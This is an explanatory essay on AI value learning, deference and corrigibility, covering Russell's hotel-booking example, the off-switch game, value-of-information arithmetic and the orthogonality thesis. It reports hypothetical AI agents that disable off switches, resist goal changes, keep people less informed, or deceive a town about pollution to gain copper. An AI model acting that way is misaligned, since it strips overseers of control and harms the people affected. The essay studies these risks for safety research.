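# Would an advanced AI find out what people value, or assume it already knows?

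## What is the difference between finding out what people value and assuming it?

Value learning aims to have an AI work out what people want from evidence, such as what they do and say, instead of having its goal written down in advance. Several proposals for keeping very capable AI systems safe depend on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is about to book her a room in an expensive hotel, but it does not know whether she would enjoy the comfort or resent the bill. Rob can book immediately on its best guess, or it can ask Alice and wait for a yes or no. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells the example with Russell's numbers, on which booking immediately is better than doing nothing, and asking first is better than either.

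Asking Alice in this way is deference, which means the assistant proposes an action and leaves the decision to a person. Rob could also find out what she wants by going through her past bookings or reading what she wrote to a friend about the trip. Or it could assume, for instance by reasoning that most customers with her income say yes to this hotel. But finding out helps Alice only if Rob is trying to serve her. A sales program that belongs to the hotel might know her tastes far better than Rob does and use that knowledge to sell her the suite.

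### Knowing, caring and worth

The sales program knows what Alice values and is not moved by it. People often run the two together when they ask whether an advanced AI will "understand human values", and they tend to fold in a further matter, which is whether the AI will think that people are worth anything. To know what someone values is to be able to state or predict correctly what they want. To be moved by it is to treat the fact that they want something as a reason to bring it about. (With machines, "know" and "want" are shorthand for what a system can predict and what its choices tend to promote.)

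Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, uses contraception to show that understanding an intention differs from pursuing it. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. An AI could likewise understand what its programmers meant without pursuing it, so Soares argues that its designers have to build it to pursue human intentions as well as understand them.

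Philosophers discuss an older version of the problem using the "amoralist", a rational person who makes moral judgements and remains indifferent to them. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, can explain such a person because it holds that belief never motivates anyone without an accompanying desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), this is probably still the dominant view, though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Thomas Scanlon and others argue instead that a moral belief can motivate by itself. If they are right, it may seem that a clever enough machine would come to care about people simply by learning about them.

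Hume's opponents are talking about beliefs such as "it is right to keep this promise". "Alice wants the cheaper room" is a plain factual belief. It is like the encyclopedia's example of believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which doesn't motivate anyone to take the drug unless they also want to get well or think they ought to. Even an opponent of Hume needs the further belief that one ought to take Alice's wish into account to get from her wish to a motive. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a popular argument that skips this step, which holds that a smart mind will truly understand the pain of others and so will inevitably care about it.

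Worth concerns Alice herself, not her taste in hotels. People could have three kinds of worth to an AI. The first is usefulness, since people pay for its electricity, repair its hardware and supply its data. The second is interest, as when an entomologist studies a wasp colony's habits in great detail but feels no duty towards it. The third is moral standing, also called moral status. A being has it if it matters morally for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. For example, an animal has standing if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

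Good treatment doesn't reliably show whether those treated well are valued for their own sake or for some other reason. According to the encyclopedia, Kant opposed cruelty to animals because people who grow used to it might go on to mistreat humans. That argument protects animals without giving them any moral standing. Similarly, an AI could be considerate to everyone it deals with because people are useful to it. The difference would show only when something else could do the same job with fewer resources, because an AI that valued people for their own sake would still have a reason to treat them well.

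### Three kinds of system

How knowing and caring relate in an AI depends a good deal on how its makers built it. The textbook design, the fixed-goal agent, has a reward function (many writers say "utility function"), which is a rule that scores how good each outcome is. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper that Russell wrote with three colleagues, describes such an agent as one that "takes its reward function for granted". Russell's usual example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

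An agent with a fixed goal may learn a great deal about people without changing that goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises some function U and then discovers that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U\*. The agent rates every future by U, and a future in which it pursues U\* scores badly. By default, the discovery therefore gives it an incentive to stop the programmers from making the change, and perhaps to deceive them about it.

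A value learner aims to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and revises them as evidence comes in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted two approaches in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 14*, a post for an online reading group on the book, designers can either work out what people value and code it into the AI, or specify a way for the AI to find out. The second approach leaves most of the hard intellectual work to the machine.

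It also carries a difficulty that ordinary learning lacks. An agent that learns the height of a mountain has no stake in the answer. An agent that learns values, as Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out, already has some values at the time, and these can affect how willing it is to take on new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. For this reason researchers treat corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a separate property from value learning. Soares and Fallenstein's paper asks four things of a corrigible system:

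- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it builds.

A system can try to learn about people and still assume it already knows what they value. Soares and colleagues imagine one whose makers told it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would also resist anyone who tried to turn it off to avoid being drugged, because it was never uncertain about the instruction itself.

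Trained language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, fit neither description well. A developer trains a large network to predict text, most of it by people, and then trains it further by rewarding some responses over others. The developer may write down how the model ought to behave, but any goals the model has come from the training, and nobody wrote those down. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith notes that such a model has to learn human concepts like helpfulness and honesty very early. He grants that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motivations.

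Carlsmith adds that evolution had no such opportunity. Natural selection could not have directed human motives toward genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. This weakens the contraception story as a forecast about language models, though the story still shows that an agent can know about a goal without caring about it. Carlsmith is not confident about the outcome either. He finds it quite plausible that current training produces motives that are strange by human standards, and he wants developers to aim for systems that follow instructions safely even if it does.

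Another reason to treat language models separately from the other two designs is that they may not fit much of the theory about when an agent will ask or defer, which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Neth grants this assumption for the sake of argument, but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind these models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A theorem about value learners therefore applies to a language model only to the extent that the model behaves like a value learner, which has to be tested by experiment.

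### The hope of learning by watching

The case for value learning began as a worry about written goals. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Soares shows why it is hard to be sure, using the example of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, that is told to find a cure for cancer that does not harm the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for tests. The people who set the goal would object to all three, but did not think to say so.

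Soares compares learning what people value to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a formal rule that picks out a cat, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats from examples. Perhaps a system could learn what people value in a similarly indirect way. Russell had been working on one such method, inverse reinforcement learning, since the late 1990s. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) gives the example of a robot that learns the value of coffee to humans by watching a typical person's morning routine. The robot could also learn from an enormous store of writing and film about people doing things and other people reacting.

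That article set out three principles for designing such machines:

1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible, and it has no other purpose.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those values are.
3. The machine learns about them by observing the choices that people make.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell changed "values" to "preferences" and "choices" to "behaviour". He used "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The principles are guidance for the people who design AI, not commands to type into it.

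The first principle leaves out self-preservation, which Isaac Asimov's third law requires of robots. Russell, in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, called such a law unnecessary, because a machine that exists to help people already has a reason to keep itself working, but only as long as that helps them. The second principle matters most for safety, because a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to heed a person shouting "stop". A machine that is unsure can treat the shout as information about what people want, which is where the third principle applies.

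Rob needs all three to ask about the hotel for the right reason. If Rob had some other purpose, it would treat Alice's answer only as a fact to exploit. If it were certain of her wishes, it would have no reason to ask. And if it did not count what she says and does as evidence of what she wants, it would learn nothing from her "no".

A value learner of Russell's kind finds out what people value, but its designers have built in one large assumption, that those values are worth serving. Rob is unsure what Alice wants but never unsure whether her wants count, because the first principle settles that.

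Russell acknowledged that learning what people value is difficult. People are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. They also disagree with one another, and some are evil and should be "neither helped nor emulated". He still thought machines could learn enough to pose no threat to humanity, partly because companies would have a commercial reason to make sure they did. He expected the whole industry to go out of business if one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it had not learned the cat's sentimental value.

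### Why observing always involves assuming

Every observer relies on assumptions, so systems don't divide neatly into those that observe people and those that make assumptions about them. In another of Russell's examples from the 80,000 Hours interview, someone walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. Anyone watching would say that they saw a person withdraw cash, but the person might be a thief with a secret code, or an actor. If the person steps back and does the whole thing again, the watcher begins to wonder why, and then sees a film camera, which explains it. The watcher saw only movement and inferred its purpose from what they already believed about people and cash machines.

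A learning system needs similar beliefs, including one about how wants lead to actions. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), methods such as inverse reinforcement learning rely on the assumption that a person acts effectively to get what they want. Suppose Alice once chose a hotel beside a motorway because she misread the map. A system that held strictly to this assumption would conclude that she does not mind traffic noise.

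The assistant's starting belief matters just as much. Suppose Alice grumbles about hotel prices, and people who would refuse the expensive room are three times as likely to grumble as people who would accept it. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that started at even odds now puts the chance that she wants the room at 25 per cent. An assistant that started at 90 per cent drops only to 75 per cent, and one that started at 100 per cent stays there whatever Alice says. Russell guards against this last case by requiring the machine to give every possible preference some probability, however small.

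A strong prior is not a fault in itself. Russell expects machines to build a "general prior" about human preferences from books, including novels, and then refine it for each person they deal with. For example, a machine might learn that someone is vegan and voted for Donald Trump, and try to reconcile the two. An assistant with a good general prior can skip many questions, which most users would appreciate. So the difference between finding out and assuming is one of degree, and depends on how far evidence could still change what the system does and whether the system waits for that evidence when a mistake would be serious.

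Even a system that readily asks questions must assume something about which ones are worth asking. Soares imagines a learner that has seen examples of happy people, all marked as good, and has to find out which features matter. It spends the first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy people need to have brains.

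## When does it pay an AI to find out before it acts?

The learner asked about wind patterns because, from what it had seen so far, wind might have been what made the examples good. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the asker does. The value of information measures how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing.

Let p(s) be the probability the agent gives to each state of the world s, for instance each degree to which Alice might enjoy the hotel, and let u(a, s) be the utility of taking action a in that state. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the best average:

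V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

An agent that first hears an answer e can revise its probabilities to p(s | e) and choose the best action for that answer. Averaging over the answers it might hear gives

V(ask) = Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) · u(a, s)

The value of information is V(ask) minus V(now). In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that it is never negative if the answer is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer odds based on more evidence, when each set of odds is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of Good's result in the 1920s but never published it, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the result again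 in 1954.

The two formulas differ only in the order of two steps. An agent that acts now has to pick one action to cover every answer it might have heard, while an agent that asks first can pick a different action for each answer. If it picks the same action every time, it does as well as if it had not asked. So the gain is zero when the same action is best whatever the answer, and positive otherwise. Hosiasson's example was a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, which is worthwhile only in fine weather. A forecast is worth something to him only if a bad one would keep him at home.

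All these probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an assistant that is certain but wrong about what Alice wants will calculate that asking her has zero value.

### What Good's theorem takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists several conditions that the proof assumes without stating. One is that finding out must not change what the agent wants to know about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Neth points out that Rob's proposal might do this to Alice, for instance if she had never thought of staying anywhere expensive until Rob brought it up.

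The agent must also be certain that it will respond to the answer by updating its probabilities according to Bayes' rule (philosophers call this conditionalization) and then choosing the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would do better to skip the experiment.

Finally, Good's theorem depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it, and Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for agents who follow this theory. The example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take the closed box alone. She now offers you a free look inside the closed box. An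 evidential decision theorist would refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both boxes is evidence that the closed one is empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophy blog post that examines the proof's presuppositions, calls the usual statement of the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

### The price of a question

Russell's hotel example meets all of these conditions. The room's utility to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, and Rob considers every value in that range equally likely, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the room is worth 30 to her on average. If she says no, nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

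Asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking, because it avoids the 40 per cent of cases where Alice dislikes the room and would be worse off by 20 on average. So Rob should ask as long as the drawbacks of the question, including Alice's time and irritation, add up to less than 8.

Now suppose that Rob is more confident, and puts the utility anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does slightly better by asking, but only if the question annoys Alice by less than half a unit.

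The risk of delay can make waiting worse than acting now. If the room might sell out while Rob waits for a reply, the unsure Rob should still wait unless the chance of losing it is above 44 per cent. Above that, the expected value of waiting falls from 18 to less than the 10 he expects from acting now. For the confident Rob, a chance of 1 in 81 is enough to make waiting a mistake.

The value of asking first also depends on whether Rob can undo the booking. If Alice could cancel for free once she saw it, booking first would also be worth 18, and asking would add nothing. With a cancellation fee of 5, booking first is worth about 16.1, so asking adds about 1.9. If the hotel gives no refunds, asking adds the full 8. An assistant can therefore reasonably act first and correct mistakes afterwards where they are easy to reverse, and has most reason to ask first where they are permanent.

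### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this reasoning into a general model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot wants the person's utility to be high and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, such as disabling the off switch.

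They prove that if the person is rational, and so allows the action exactly when U is not negative, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

- P(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive, which is the good that a robot loses by switching itself off;
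- P(U < 0) × the average size of U when it is negative, which is the harm that a robot does by acting at once.

For the unsure Rob, these are 18 and 8, so the advantage is 8. For the confident Rob, they are 40.5 and 0.5, so the advantage is only 0.5. The theorem applies even to a robot that is almost sure its action is good. Such a robot can reason that if the person stops it, the action must have been bad, and it did not want to take a bad action.

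Waiting helps the robot only because the person's choice carries information about U. If the robot were switched off at random, regardless of whether its action was good, waiting would mean choosing randomly between acting and doing nothing. On average, that can't be better than picking whichever of the two has the higher expected value.

Real people fall somewhere between the rational person and the lightning. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car is quite sure what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of it. To study the cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues model a person who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

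Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ measures how sharply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for them. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by ignoring the person.

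In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality. They found that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

A robot that is certain of a person's utility has nothing to gain from waiting for that person's decision. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting; otherwise, it is unwilling to wait. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a penalty for each message the robot sends and show that it then never defers, however rational the person is. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for messaging them.

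Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues found that making the robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

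### When the answer may be wrong

The theorem assumes that a yes from Alice means she wants the room. Neth's 2025 paper examines what happens if it might not. Rob could mishear her, or she could be lying, perhaps to herself. Let e be the probability that her answer is the opposite of the truth. The confident Rob thinks that Alice wants the room with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and does not want it with probability 0.1, in which case it is worth −5. If Rob defers, Alice gets the room in two kinds of case: she wants it and says so, or she doesn't want it and says yes by mistake. Deferring is then worth

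0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking without asking is worth 40. Deferring to Alice is worth the same when 41e = 0.5, or e is about 1.2 per cent. If her answers mislead more often than that, the confident Rob does better to book without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, even though Rob meets all of its conditions, because deferring is a different option from learning. An agent that learns can choose freely after hearing the answer, but one that defers has to do what the answer says, so it gives up the option of hearing a no and booking anyway. Suppose that e is 2 per cent. If Alice says no, the confident Rob works out that there is still a 15.5 per cent chance that she wants the room. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would gain much more from it if she wants the room than she would lose if she doesn't. A Rob that was free to ignore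 her would therefore book whatever she said, so listening to her would be worth 40, the same as not asking, while deferring to her is worth 39.7.

A no from Alice can change Rob's mind only below the threshold of 1.2 per cent, where learning and deferring are both worth something. Above it, her answer is worth nothing to Rob, and a rule that forced him to obey it would have a downside. Good's theorem guarantees only that an assistant will always be willing to hear what Alice thinks, which Neth calls "cold comfort" if the assistant then goes ahead regardless.

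Neth doubts that designers could make the assistant assume that people's answers are always accurate. An AI that ruled out people misleading it about what they want would do badly at many real tasks, and at games like *Diplomacy*, in which players make and break alliances. Developers would be unlikely to use such a system for anything important.

### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also objects that some agents do not even value learning. People are often more cautious than expected utility theory recommends, and developers may want AI systems to be similarly cautious. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory for such agents, an agent starts from the worst outcome and gives each possible improvement less weight than its probability. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid free information.

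Suppose Rob thinks the room is worth 45 to Alice with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and can look at a free clue to her tastes that is right 96 per cent of the time. An ordinary maximiser would book the room even after a discouraging clue, so it has no reason to avoid looking. Suppose instead that Rob is cautious and weights each improvement by the square of its probability. Booking without looking then scores −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5. If Rob looks and the clue is discouraging, it will not book, although more than a quarter of discouraging clues are misleading. Looking first therefore gives Rob a 99.6 per cent chance of avoiding the bad outcome and an 86.4 per cent chance of booking a room that Alice likes, for a score of −5 + 0.996² × 5 + 0.864² × 45, or about 33.6. Rob prefers not to look because it can foresee that a misleading clue might stop it from booking a room Alice would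 like.

Imprecise probabilities can have a similar effect. An agent with too little evidence to settle on a single probability might use a range, such as "between 30 and 90 per cent", and it may avoid information if it also dislikes ambiguity. Neth thinks designers could have good reasons to build AI systems this way. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit an agent with imprecise probabilities to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. A designer who adopted one of the theories they prefer would still have no guarantee that the agent would gather the evidence.

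Even an agent that maximises expected utility and uses exact probabilities may doubt its own ability to update. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that such an agent can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information. In the hotel example, suppose the confident Rob thinks there is a probability d that a fault will make it take Alice's no for a yes and her yes for a no. Hearing her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41d, so Rob does better not to listen if d is above 1.2 per cent. Being free to ignore Alice doesn't help, because the fault would affect the same faculty Rob would use to decide whether to ignore her.

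Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubts in advanced systems. First, exact Bayesian updating is at least as hard as a large class of problems that computers struggle with, including the travelling salesperson problem, so a real system can only approximate it. Second, a capable AI would presumably realise that it is a physical device and can malfunction.

How much this matters depends on how much the agent stood to gain by listening. By the same arithmetic, the unsure Rob would want to hear from Alice as long as the chance of garbling her answer was below about 31 per cent. So these objections weaken the claim that a value learner will always ask more than they weaken the claim that it will usually ask. Neth accepts that Rob might defer to Alice most of the time. But Russell hoped for "provably beneficial" AI, and a single failure could be irreversible.

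### Should an AI always defer?

A natural reply to Neth is that an AI should not always defer. If people sometimes give the wrong answer, an assistant that always obeys them will sometimes harm them. A self-driving car, for example, should not obey a toddler. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a robot must sometimes depart from a person's orders to do better for them than obedience would. If the confident Rob's beliefs about Alice are right, booking despite her no gives her the best result on average.

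Neth agrees that Rob is being rational, but replies that whether he defers now depends on his prior. Suppose G is the good that the assistant expects from acting when the person wants it to, and L is the harm it expects from acting when they don't, each multiplied by its probability. The assistant does better to act without deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds L / (L + G). That threshold is 8/26, or 31 per cent, for the unsure Rob and 0.5/41, or about 1 per cent, for the confident Rob. If Alice's answers mislead 5 per cent of the time, the unsure Rob asks her and the confident Rob does not, even though she would give both the same reply. Unless her answers are perfectly reliable, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

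The off-switch game makes the assistant uncertain about what people value because nobody knows how to write those values down. Neth argues that writing down the right prior over them is presumably just as hard, so the game moves the difficulty without removing it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation offers some support. If the robot's model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot never entirely stops making bad choices.

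High stakes don't necessarily make an AI ask before it acts. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. Even this AI might not ask, because G and L can grow together without changing the threshold, which stays at 1.2 per cent when every utility in the hotel example is multiplied by a million. The threshold changes only if the assistant thinks that a mistake would be much worse than a success would be good. If the confident Rob believed that an unwanted booking would lower Alice's utility by 200 instead of 5, it would defer to her unless her answers were misleading more than 33 per cent of the time. So an AI will ask about the sky if its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that people would hate an orange one, and its designers would have to get that prior right beforehand.

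### When the AI knows something the person does not

Alice knows all that matters about her own taste in hotels. In many other cases the assistant will have information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version of the game in which each side sees only part of the situation. In their main example a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

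| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. The person can't tell which code it is. On version 1.0 the average result would be −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it would be +2, so she agrees. The average result of this policy over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

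Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, more than any other. The best policy for both of them therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal.

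The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that the AI can always leave the decision to her without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything relevant that it knows. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask.

Partial remedies can make an AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a person who sees only the first digit gets the best result from an AI that always asks. If she sees the full number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the joint payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because her extra knowledge lets them divide the work better. Giving the AI a few more messages to send can also reduce how often it defers.

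A more worrying result applies to people who do not infer anything from being asked, as many would not. More information can lead such a person to make worse decisions. When it would, an AI that wants the best outcome for her has an incentive to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. The policies in their examples serve the person's interests, as far as the payoffs describe them. But the payoffs may leave out things she cares about, which could include staying in control. And people would most want to be able to stop an AI that knows much more than its users.

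### People who cannot choose

So far we have assumed that the person has a single ranking of the options, even if they sometimes misreport it. Benavoli and colleagues argue that building this assumption into an AI makes it less willing to defer. Alice may care about both comfort and money but have no fixed rate of exchange between them. If Rob insists on a yes or a no, she might give comfort more weight on Monday and accept the room, then give money more weight on Tuesday and refuse it. Neither answer is a mistake, but to an assistant that assumes she has one consistent ranking, they look like random errors. An assistant that is sure of its own estimate never does best by deferring to someone who makes random errors.

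The same thing can happen when developers train language models on human preferences. They commonly show people two answers and make them pick the better one, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that this procedure is "flawed from the start". They propose letting people leave options unranked and having the AI learn several utility functions for each person instead of one. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action is then clearly better than deferring to them. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because when the person's aims conflict, no action may be clearly better than any other.

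They also reply to criticisms much like Neth's. One is that exact Bayesian updating is difficult. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that used rough approximations to Bayesian updating deferred about as often as one that used a more exact method. So tracking uncertainty approximately is much better than not tracking it at all. Another criticism is that people's answers can be misleading. They build human error into the model from the beginning, but they prove that deferring is then best only sometimes, depending on the robot's estimates and the size of the errors, which is close to what Neth claimed. They also accept that an AI might update badly, or decide not to update at all, and call this an open problem.

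For the off switch itself, they instead propose that the AI rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of success at its tasks, and compare options by task success only when they are equally obedient. It would then stop when told to, however confident it was that stopping was a mistake. If obedience were only worth a large number of points, an AI with enough tasks to finish could always find that the tasks were worth more. The method suits simple, clear orders. Applied literally to a rule like "do not kill", it would keep the AI from ever driving a car, since every journey carries a small risk of a death.

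## Would an AI with goals of its own study what people value?

Rob asks Alice about the hotel because it wants what is good for her. A fixed-goal agent lacks that reason, since its goal does not depend on what she wants, but it may have other reasons to learn what people value. People own things it needs, and they can help it, obstruct it or switch it off. An agent that knows what they care about can predict what they will do, offer them trades they will accept, find arguments that persuade them and avoid provoking them.

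### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose an AI runs a copper mine and its only goal is to produce as much copper as it can. It can keep digging the old pit, which will yield 100 units whatever anyone thinks. Or it can open a new pit beside a town, which will yield 120 units if the residents accept it and 60 if they resist with lawsuits and blockades. The AI considers the two reactions equally likely, so it expects the new pit to yield 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 60 = 90 units on average. Without more information, it stays with the old pit.

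Now suppose the AI can find out beforehand what the residents value, and so how they would react. If they would accept the new pit, the AI opens it and gets 120 units of copper. If they would resist, it keeps using the old pit and gets 100. The average is 110, so the AI would give up as much as 10 units to find out.

The residents' wishes matter in this calculation only through their effect on copper. If they would resist the new pit because it would pollute their river, the AI spares the river only because 60 is less than 100.

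The information is worth more if the AI can also address the residents' objection. Suppose piping the waste elsewhere would satisfy them but leave the AI with 8 fewer units of copper. The AI would then get 112 units in the bad case and 116 on average, so it would give up as many as 16 to learn what the objection was. But perhaps it could hide the pollution until the pit was finished and lose only 5 units. Its average would then be 117.5, and it would deceive the town to save 3 units of copper. The AI needs the same knowledge for the fair deal as for the deception, and it would choose whichever left it with more copper.

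### Could it understand people and stay unmoved?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI clever enough to work this out might still not see that the river matters more than a little extra copper, though many people expect that it would. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

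The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner. Some philosophers prefer a richer definition, under which nobody with a pointless goal counts as intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, answers that the choice of word would not change what a powerful machine could do. That seems right, but Bostrom's narrower definition leaves open whether skill at planning tends to come with other capacities, such as sympathy, in the systems that people build.

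The thesis also assumes that anything able to work out how to reach a goal could have that goal. Arbital gives the example of aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so a machine that wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid. In *Orthogonality*, another online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. Their cube-maker might calculate better than any human which action is most moral, and could "ace a written exam on ethics", but it would still do whatever made the most cubes.

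This premise is harder to test. A person who makes paperclips for money has ordinary human motives for the work, and a mind without those motives might not function as well. Arbital separates a weak form of the thesis, that some paperclip-making agent is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient in any way. The strong form would be false if the agent had to be made slightly less intelligent to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. In favour of the strong form, theorists can write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that pursue any goal, and Arbital reports no known reason why realistic versions should be possible for kind goals but not for paperclips.

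The Humean view that beliefs alone never motivate would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent agent might never form them. According to Arbital, the thesis does contradict the stronger view that knowing what is right would motivate any mind. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if something like this view were true, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

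The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and Arbital stresses that kind agents are among them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the thesis doesn't imply anything about how easy each type is to make. So it refutes the argument that a superintelligence must care about people, but it can't show that one probably won't.

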